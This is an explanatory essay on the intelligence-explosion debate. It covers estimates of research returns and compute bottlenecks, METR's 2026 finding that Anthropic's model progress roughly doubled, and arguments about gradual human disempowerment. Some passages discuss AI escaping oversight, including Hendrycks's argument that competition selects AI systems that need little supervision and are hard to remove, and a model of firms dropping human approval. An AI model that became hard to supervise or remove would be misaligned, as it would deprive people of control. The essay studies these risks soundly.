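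Forethought collected measurements of efficiency from several fields. Image-recognition systems took 15 to 16 months to become twice as efficient, translation systems four to six, and Go-playing systems four. For language models, Epoch AI estimated about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14. Another estimate, based on the cost of running the models, was 3.6 months, though some of the fall in cost came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought settled on about six months. It measured effort by the number of human researchers and concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than effort, which would put *r* above 1.

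Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI were less confident. They found in 2024 that *r* might be above 1, but the evidence was imperfect and varied between fields, according to Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The two groups' results are not independent, because Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, acknowledges that both of Forethought's papers draw heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues.

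Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at about 1, on the assumption that efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year. They also list other published estimates of how fast efficiency grows. Some cover only pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, and others cover the whole of AI development. If research effort triples every year, these estimates imply very different values of *r*:

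| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whole process, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Whole process, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The growth of effort is uncertain too. If effort had only doubled every year, every value in the last column would be about 1.6 times as high. The published data are therefore compatible with both fading progress and a rapid runaway. They also come from years in which people did almost all the research, and *r* may change when AI takes over that research.

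### When research runs short of chips

The condition *r* > 1 assumes that research effort rises in step with the number of AI researchers. But researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a laboratory has 100 times as many researchers and the same chips, each researcher can run only a hundredth as many experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. A careful researcher might learn as much from one well-designed experiment as a careless one learns from ten. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is 0, extra researchers add nothing without extra chips, just as extra drivers add nothing without extra cars. If σ is between 0 and 1, extra researchers help at first, but the fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on total effort. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

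Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula to combine researchers and chips into research effort. If both count equally and the number of chips stays the same, it gives these results:

| Increase in researchers | Effort at σ = 0.5 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

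If σ is above 1, a runaway still only requires *r* to be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is stricter because only part of the research effort comes from thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts that part at about 70%, roughly labour's share of R&D spending, so *r* would have to be above about 1.4. At *r* = 1.25, the second doubling would take 12.9 months instead of 10.4, and progress would fade.

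If σ is below 1, a runaway is possible only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, since human researchers could then set off a runaway without help from AI.

They tried to estimate σ from how AI companies spent their money. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily replace researchers with chips will buy many more chips per employee. They had 27 company-years of data, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

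The main estimate of σ was 2.58, which would mean that thinking can replace chips very well. Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that what matters is the number of experiments nearly as large as the company's newest models. As the models grow, a given number of chips allows fewer such experiments. Under this assumption, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that thinking cannot replace large experiments at all.

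Both estimates are fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio itself is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The first estimate fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. They call this result qualitatively similar, but in their model a value below 1 reverses the conclusion.

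Later work has not settled the matter. The 2026 paper that Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with Cunningham calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data are too weak and the models too crude, and that researchers should run targeted experiments instead. A laboratory could, for example, give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

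Forethought accepts that a shortage of chips would slow progress but thinks AI researchers could work around it, because more efficient software reduces the computing power that experiments need and shortens training runs. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't help if experiments must grow along with the newest models. Better algorithms improve the experimental model and the newest one equally, so an experiment of the required size still needs as many chips as before. The disagreement is largely about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models.

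The estimates of 1.5 and 2.5 times a year for small and large models come from a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which suggests that some improvements help mainly in large training runs. Without more chips for training, such improvements would eventually stop helping. But researchers may have developed algorithms of this kind because they had ever more chips to use. With a fixed supply, they might look for different ones.

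A shortage of human research labour, as well as of chips, could limit self-improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI can replace that labour, leaving out the chips needed for experiments and training. In its model, better AI does more work per chip and also takes over tasks that only people could do before. The tasks depend on one another, so extra automated work adds little while people are still struggling with the rest. More efficient AI cannot make up for this indefinitely unless the human share of the tasks also keeps shrinking.

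The supply of chips will not really be fixed either, because companies can spend what they earn from better AI on more chips. This makes a runaway more likely, but factories and data centres take time to build, so this feedback is slower than software improvement.

### Thorstad and Chollet

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, he accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with the ability to design things. He also says that many of Nick Bostrom's examples describe how AI might improve rapidly without giving evidence that it will, and that others, such as the idea that a single insight about software could set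 off an intelligence explosion, merely restate the hypothesis.

Chalmers partly answers this with another version of the argument, which does not mention intelligence. It starts from any ability that helps its owner build systems with more of that ability, as programming might. It then requires a connection between that ability and something people care about, such as scientific skill. This avoids the confusion, but someone still has to show that the connection exists, and Chalmers called its strength an open question.

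Thorstad's objection about growth is harder to answer because the estimates of *r*, though the right kind of evidence, fall on both sides of 1. As he says, the hypothesis remains unproven, but the estimates give no strong reason to think it false.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, went further and argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He observed that none of the billions of human brains has designed an intelligence greater than itself (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). This is weak evidence, because hardly any of those people tried, and most of them lived before computers. Chollet was also writing about a single brain working alone, but large groups of people build AI, and AI systems doing research could work in large groups too.

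Chollet's argument about the environment is stronger. In his summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he wrote that intelligence depends on its situation. A brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, other people and a culture, and people keep much of their intelligence in their civilisation. He thought that the environment, rather than the brain, now limits human intelligence. If so, a better brain in the same environment would not achieve much more.

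A contributor to a forum discussion, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, replied that a machine only has to outperform people in the universe it shares with them, not be intelligent in every conceivable environment. This answers the claim that no intelligence is truly general, but it does not address the bottleneck. A better reply is that AI systems doing research would start with everything people have written down and could add to it much faster than people do.

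They would still have to wait for the results of experiments. In AI research, the most important part of the environment is probably the supply of chips, so Chollet's objection amounts to saying that σ is low. He may be right, but the existing estimates are too uncertain to rule out an explosion.

### What a runaway would leave open

Even if *r* is well above 1, the acceleration might be confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities need to grow for the acceleration to continue. A laboratory's AI could get better at writing software every month and still not be much use for running a company or winning a war.

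A machine with broad abilities might still take instructions. Good saw this as a separate question. He called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers leaves out this condition when he quotes the sentence. We cannot tell from the growth equation whether a machine would meet the condition.

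A runaway would, however, leave people less time to decide what to do. In the example with *r* = 1.25, the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year. By the tenth doubling, the software would become about 3.6 times as efficient during a six-month safety review.

But the company would still own the chips, so it could slow an explosion down. In the simple equation, taking half of the chips away from its AI researchers would halve both research effort and the growth rate. Even at *r* = 1.25, efficiency would have to double five more times before progress was as fast as before, and the company could cut the supply again long before then. Chalmers thought that if an explosion didn't happen, the most likely reason would be that people, or the machines themselves, chose not to continue, although he doubted that anyone could prevent it for ever.

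## How much AI now speeds up its own development

Estimates of *r* rest on years of mostly human research, but by 2026 researchers could look for AI's effect directly by checking whether a company's models were improving faster than before. The most detailed attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was probably improving them about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and thought most of the difference came from using AI.

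### What METR examined

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of test scores, computing, headcount, code and the use of AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

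The records included scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's researchers can work with such models long before launch, so outsiders who count only launches see the progress late. METR relied on Anthropic's scores and, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

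The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The new trend is about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that redraws METR's chart. The old trend would have been about 15 points a year, and twelve months of recent progress would have taken almost 23 months at that pace.

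Other ways of analysing such scores give different answers:

| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| METR, with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| dprkay, allowing for a one-off jump | 1.63 times |

### How firm the estimate is

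The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa points out that it leaves out the choice of which models to include. The index also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, because its points are not a natural unit like metres. Someone has to decide how many points a model gains by going from solving 60% of a hard test to solving 80%. Changing this assumption moved METR's estimate between 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, and 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

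The result also depends on the old pace. If Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, a return to normal would look like an acceleration. If its normal pace was 20 points a year rather than 15, for example, the new pace of 29 would be only 1.45 times as fast. METR's estimate of 1.4, which includes all developers' models, is some evidence for this, although Bot Mutiny reports that METR saw two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

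A single large improvement could also have been mistaken for a faster trend. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new type of model that scored far above its predecessors. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power to train it, in which case progress could slow down again. METR saw the internal figures and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. Later models also improved quickly, so a jump alone no longer fits the data, but dprkay found that a jump followed by a somewhat steeper trend does.

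This distinction can be drawn only with the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for one step up at Mythos and no other change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the newest internal models also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5.

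The tests mostly cover tasks whose answers a program can check. METR therefore limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and was less sure about broader work, where it may be unclear what counts as a good result. Anthropic's models also fully solve a growing share of the tests, which leaves less room to measure further gains. METR has the same difficulty with publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

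The estimate may also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much a new model could do in practice. METR judged overall that the true acceleration could easily be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, though not everyone on the team agreed even with that range.

Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially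 sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

METR's conclusion still deserves some trust because it went against its researchers' expectations. They had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, since each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last and progress depends heavily on adding chips. Most of those on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal data. They also disclosed weaknesses in the process. One team member had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Halfway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between improving its models and making them safe.

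### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR estimated that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but stressed that this was a subjective guess. AI's share had grown over time, and other causes probably contributed substantially when the acceleration began in late 2025.

If the 80% refers to the extra pace, and Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, then AI made the company about 1.7 times as fast, rather than twice as fast. The extra pace equals 1.0 times the old pace, of which AI accounts for 0.8 and other causes for 0.2. Without AI's added contribution, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace, and 2 / 1.2 is about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.1 at the high end.

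The interviews suggest that AI had this effect partly by making experiments quicker to program. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI.

In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for the model Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people voted with emoji and had little reason to think hard about their answers.

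Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, a company could still be moving only twice as fast. By Amdahl's formula, if AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes about twice as fast. An experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait days for chips, and ten quick experiments may all fail.

The amount of code is a more objective but less direct measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that the increase still implies coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher achieves. His argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Colleagues at METR disagreed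 with him. Claude checked his mathematics, but no second person did.

The answer depends on how much coding matters to research. In a standard model from economics, a researcher's output is proportional to code^*a* × other work^(1 − *a*), where *a* is the importance of coding. If other work stays the same, eight times as much code has these effects:

| Importance of coding (*a*) | Research output |
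|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 times |
| 0.33 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.8 times |

If the extra code is so wordy that the true increase is only fourfold, the value in the middle row falls from 2 to 1.6. Kwa's conclusion is plausible, but a moderate change in either assumption would reverse it.

Part of the disagreement over such figures is about what they mean. After reports that Mythos had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a strict test of the claim. It would be true only if Anthropic were equally willing to keep its AI or to give it up in exchange for its technical staff working four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The post called a gain of that size very unlikely. Few of the people who voted in a Slack poll probably had such a demanding comparison in mind.

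People who know about past mistakes in estimating how much AI helps may be more careful in their own estimates. In METR's survey from early 2026, METR's own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group. METR suspected that they were thinking of its earlier trial, in which programmers wrongly believed that AI had saved them time.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than METR's findings. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements (Benzinga, 2026). Brinsa describes a private version of the report with a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a speedup of more than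 twofold seemed plausible.

METR read both the public and private versions of the report. It calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

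The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for how much AI speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a personal comment, saying that on her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

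METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in its review of the February 2026 Risk Report. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the company had looked mainly for full automation of research, although AI could greatly speed up research before then.

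In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in their ratings would affect the estimate.

The share rose from 1% to 26% in six months, but two data points are too few to show how it will grow. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who calculated that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it passes half in February 2027 and reaches 100% in early 2028. If it follows an S-shaped curve, as the spread of new technologies often does, it passes half in October 2026 and reaches 90% around the start of February 2027. It could also level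 off at 40% if the remaining work is harder to hand over.

OpenAI uses a different standard, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It said in its September 2026 post *Research acceleration* that it had reached this goal. People still direct the work and set the priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. A system that needs this much help can still save time, but only while someone experienced is available.

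### Where agents still need people

According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" and expected more soon. The twofold acceleration therefore comes mainly from people working faster with AI. This is a form of partnership, even though each person now directs much more machine work.

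In the July 2026 study *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the judges knew the questions so well that they may have been hard to please. Both companies have also released stronger models since. But the study tested whether experts find a piece of research good enough to accept, which the index leaves out. An agent can write working code and run every experiment correctly without producing a result worth publishing.

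The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks this difference undermines most forecasts of a runaway. In September 2026 he argued that OpenAI's figures for real research tasks showed little progress. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* extended the argument in November with newer data from OpenAI and Google. Well-known forecasts imply that by 2027 AI will be able to complete tasks that take a person years. They extrapolate from tests in which a program marks each answer right or wrong, and Naam objects that such tests select for tidy problems. Real projects have unclear goals and unwritten requirements.

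His main evidence is the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% reliability in the company's own work. Between June and October, this length grew far more slowly than the forecasts predicted and fell further behind them.

This is compatible with METR's finding, because Naam measures how much agents can do alone, while METR measured how fast a company improves its models. An agent that can only handle short tasks may still make its user much faster if she gives it many of them. Naam also used hardly any data from Anthropic, which he says has published less than OpenAI about its internal work. Anthropic's agents may differ from OpenAI's, or Anthropic may use its agents better.

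His evidence matters more for what happens next. If agents cannot take on longer pieces of real work, people will still have to divide each project into short tasks and check the results, and their time will limit how much further AI can speed up the research. METR did not see significant bottlenecks in algorithms, chips or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it was not confident in the conclusion.

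### From a twofold speed-up to a runaway

A company can double its pace of progress without coming near the acceleration threshold, beyond which progress keeps speeding up without more human researchers. If AI raises the pace from 15 points a year to 29 and the pace then holds steady, progress is faster but no longer accelerating.

The growth equation shows how demanding this is. Suppose AI currently doubles a laboratory's research effort, and the laboratory stops adding people and chips. Its software then becomes twice as efficient. Whether the next improvement comes faster or slower depends on how much more AI now contributes:

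| AI multiplies research effort by | New pace if *r* = 1 | New pace if *r* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (no change) | 50% | 57% |
| 3 | 75% | 86% |
| 4 | 100% | 115% |
| 5 | 125% | 144% |

As before, the table assumes that twice the effort brings twice the progress. In the second row, progress slows down even though AI helps the researchers more than ever. Even with *r* above 1, the laboratory keeps accelerating only if AI's contribution rises nearly as fast as the efficiency of its software. This happens automatically when AI does all the research, but is not guaranteed when AI assists people.

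METR's data cannot show which row Anthropic is in, because the company kept hiring and its supply of chips kept growing. A better test would hold the number of researchers and chips constant and compare the pace of progress, or estimate what the pace would have been had they stayed constant. METR had figures for headcount and computing, but Anthropic removed most of the relevant analysis from the public version.

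METR's finding is also consistent with the sceptical calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who put *r* at about 1. At that value, a laboratory that adds people, chips and AI assistance at once can speed up for as long as the total grows quickly enough. If METR is right that there are no strong diminishing returns, that would suggest a higher *r* than they estimate, but the evidence is among the material that Anthropic withheld. McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's own analysis, including where it stands against its safety policy.

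### What forecasters expect

Forecasts about AI research have recently been both too low and too high. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. But the real tasks that agents complete at OpenAI are much shorter than the forecasts Naam examined had predicted.

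*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research and soon surpassing people. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's acceleration is several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam finds that agents' ability to complete long tasks is far behind it. The scenario can be right about one of these and wrong about the other. So far, companies have gained more speed from agents with limited independence than *AI 2027* assumed.

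Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that companies could choose to stop. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

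A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers was more tentative. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, it reported that some extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Naam's objection applies to any such extrapolation that relies on test results, because such projects involve far more of the unclear goals and unwritten requirements that tests leave out.

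Broader panels expect much slower change. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026, the median expert put the arrival of artificial general intelligence at 2050, and the median "superforecaster", a person with an outstanding record of predictions, put it at 2047. Both dates assume it arrives before 2100. The survey defined it as AI that does better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI could take over AI research long before it met that standard. The institute has warned that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and the panel answered months before METR published its findings.

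Some predictions can be tested soon. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI increased the value of their work by a factor of two in March 2026, and they expected the factor to rise to 2.5 a year later, a much smaller rise than they reported for the previous year.

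## Why organisations hand decisions to machines

Organisations could lose control to machines by handing over one decision after another because a machine does the work better or more cheaply. This could happen even if AI research never accelerates out of control and no AI system turns against its owners. Hancock expects the search for profit to cause this loss of control in workplaces. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole societies, arguing that small improvements in AI could end people's influence over the economy, culture and the state without any takeover.

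### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that large institutions serve people tolerably well today, for two reasons. People control them directly by voting and choosing what to buy, and institutions depend on people to do their work. A factory stops if its workers walk out, and a government cannot suppress a protest if its soldiers refuse to shoot. They think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society without it.

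If machines do the work, people can no longer stop something by refusing to work on it. Their direct control may then weaken too, because people who earn less have less to spend, and a government that can manage without their cooperation has less reason to respect their votes. Where an institution already rewards harmful behaviour, such as selling addictive products, machines may also pursue the reward more effectively than people.

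People could lose economic influence without getting poorer. Suppose they spend $70 billion a year in a $100 billion economy, and trade between automated firms then expands the economy to $1,000 billion while their spending stays the same. They could buy as much as before, but their share of spending would drop from 70% to 7%, so most firms would depend on other customers.

Culture has always relied on people to adopt ideas and pass them on, which limits how far it can drift from what they want. That limit weakens if AI systems write, select and discuss most of what circulates. States also need people, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that depend on oil revenue often take little notice of their citizens, and Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's 2025 essays *The Intelligence Curse* predict the same of governments that depend on AI revenue. Norway is an encouraging exception, but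 it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969.

Kulveit and colleagues add that trouble in one area makes the others harder to repair. For example, a parliament could tax AI companies and give the money to citizens, but it is less likely to do so if those companies pay for election campaigns and their systems supply the news.

The weakest premise is that institutions respond to people because they need them. Slave economies depended on people who had no say in them. Pensioners have considerable political influence in many countries, although few employers need their work. Workers can use the threat to stop working only if they can organise, while the right to vote can protect people who have no work to withhold. Losing the ability to make that threat would therefore be serious, but nobody knows how well the right to vote alone would protect people.

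### Competition as a form of selection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, explained the pressure to delegate in evolutionary terms in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection needs variation, a way of passing traits on, and differences in success. AI development has all three, because developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and keep those that customers adopt. Hendrycks expects the successful systems to need little supervision and be hard to remove. He and his colleagues also described how companies that insist on checking their machines could fall behind companies that don't.

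However, selection favours whatever customers and regulators reward. If they punish firms for mistakes made by unsupervised machines, the systems that spread will be the ones people can control. Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on customers and regulators not noticing such mistakes, or caring more about price.

Individuals face a similar pressure. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) predicts that people will outsource decisions to AI until deciding for themselves only makes the results worse. They would then have to choose between their independence and a better outcome. This dilemma is real when someone wants the fastest route to the airport, but less so for personal decisions, such as a patient's choice between two treatments.

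### A model with a tipping point

Whether competition leads to a tipping point depends on how much each firm's choice affects the others. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small difference can greatly change the outcome of such a process. He imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot whatever happens, another will join if one person is already rioting, another if two are, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the person who would join one rioter needs two instead, only one person riots. The economist Thomas Schelling used similar models to explain how neighbourhoods become segregated.

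The same reasoning can illustrate how firms stop requiring human approval. Let *x* be the share of firms that already let AI act without it, and suppose that a firm that joins them gains the following amount each year:

net gain = 10*x* − 4

The numbers are invented. The 4 stands for costs that a firm bears whatever others do, such as uncaught mistakes. The 10*x* stands for advantages that grow as others join. Suppliers' systems may answer at once, for example, and customers may come to expect the same speed.

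If *x* is below 40%, a firm loses by joining. If going back were free, firms that had already joined would return to human approval and the practice would die out. Above 40%, a firm gains by joining, and each new member increases that gain, so the practice spreads to every firm.

But going back probably isn't free, because a firm may have to hire and train people again. Suppose this costs 3 and managers look one year ahead. A firm then returns only if it would otherwise lose more than 3, which happens when *x* is below 10%:

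| Share without approval | Yearly net gain | Firms that require approval | Firms that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3.5 | Keep it | Bring it back |
| 25% | −1.5 | Keep it | Carry on at a loss |
| 45% | +0.5 | Drop it | Carry on |
| 100% | +6 | None left | Carry on |

The gap between 10% and 40% is a form of lock-in. In the second row, firms that have dropped approval regret it but do not restore it. The gap is narrower when managers look further ahead, because those who look three years ahead would restore approval once the share fell below 30%.

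A temporary subsidy can also have a permanent effect. If a government paid firms 5 a year to automate their decisions, all of them would do so, even if none had automated before. When the payments stopped, each firm would still be 6 better off than if it alone stopped automating. To make firms stop, the cost of operating without approval would have to rise from 4 to more than 13.

The model does not show whether firms end up better off, because that depends on what 10*x* represents. If it is a benefit to firms that join, each gains 6 once all have joined. But it could instead be the business that hold-outs lose to faster rivals. Joining still costs 4, so the advantage of joining over staying out is the same as in the first case for any given *x*, and the tipping point does not change. Once every firm has joined, none loses business to the others, but each is 4 worse off than when they all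 required human approval. An agreement to keep human approval would therefore help every firm in the second case but hurt every firm in the first.

### What produces the tipping

A tipping point requires each firm's gain from AI to depend on what other firms choose. If the gain depended only on how good AI was, firms would adopt it one after another as it improved, with no tipping point. Going back might still be expensive for each firm, so lock-in doesn't require a tipping point.

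The firms must also be fairly similar. Suppose their costs range evenly from −4 to 12, with the same average of 4. A negative cost means that a firm gains even if it acts alone. If firms can go back for free, the share settles at two thirds wherever it starts, because the advantage from others is then worth 6.7 and two thirds of firms have costs below that. The firms still influence each other, but not enough to move the whole market to either extreme.

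Nobody has measured these quantities for real decisions. Kulveit and colleagues listed finding such thresholds as a research priority, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The same paper says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems alone.

### Work that machines cannot do

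People keep some bargaining power as long as the economy depends on work that only they can do. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such work a weak link. They assume that every task is essential, so unlimited amounts of some tasks cannot make up for a shortage of others. This means that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ, used earlier for researchers and chips) is below 1.

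If σ is 0.5, unlimited free machine work on a share *s* of the economy multiplies total output by 1 / (1 − *s*), provided people stay in their present tasks. Amdahl's formula gives the same limit:

| Share of the economy with unlimited machine work | Total output |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The remaining human work also becomes more valuable. Suppose machines become ten times as productive at half of all work while people do the other half at their old pace. Output rises by a factor of 1.8, and people earn 91% of all income for their half, up from 50%. On these assumptions, automation makes people more important to the economy until machines can do all the essential work.

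Jones and Tonetti tested their model on US data from 1950 to 2023. They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. They also estimated that 87% of the productivity growth in private business since 1950 would not have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks that year. These figures are preliminary. They are based on answers from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which the economists asked to identify the tasks firms had automated in each year, an approach they call a "heroic measurement".

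In their first forecast, AI continues the historical pattern and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In their second, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and incomes become infinite around 2060. This explosion comes only when machines take over the last weak links. Like the infinities in the growth equation for AI research, the infinite incomes mark a limit to the model's use.

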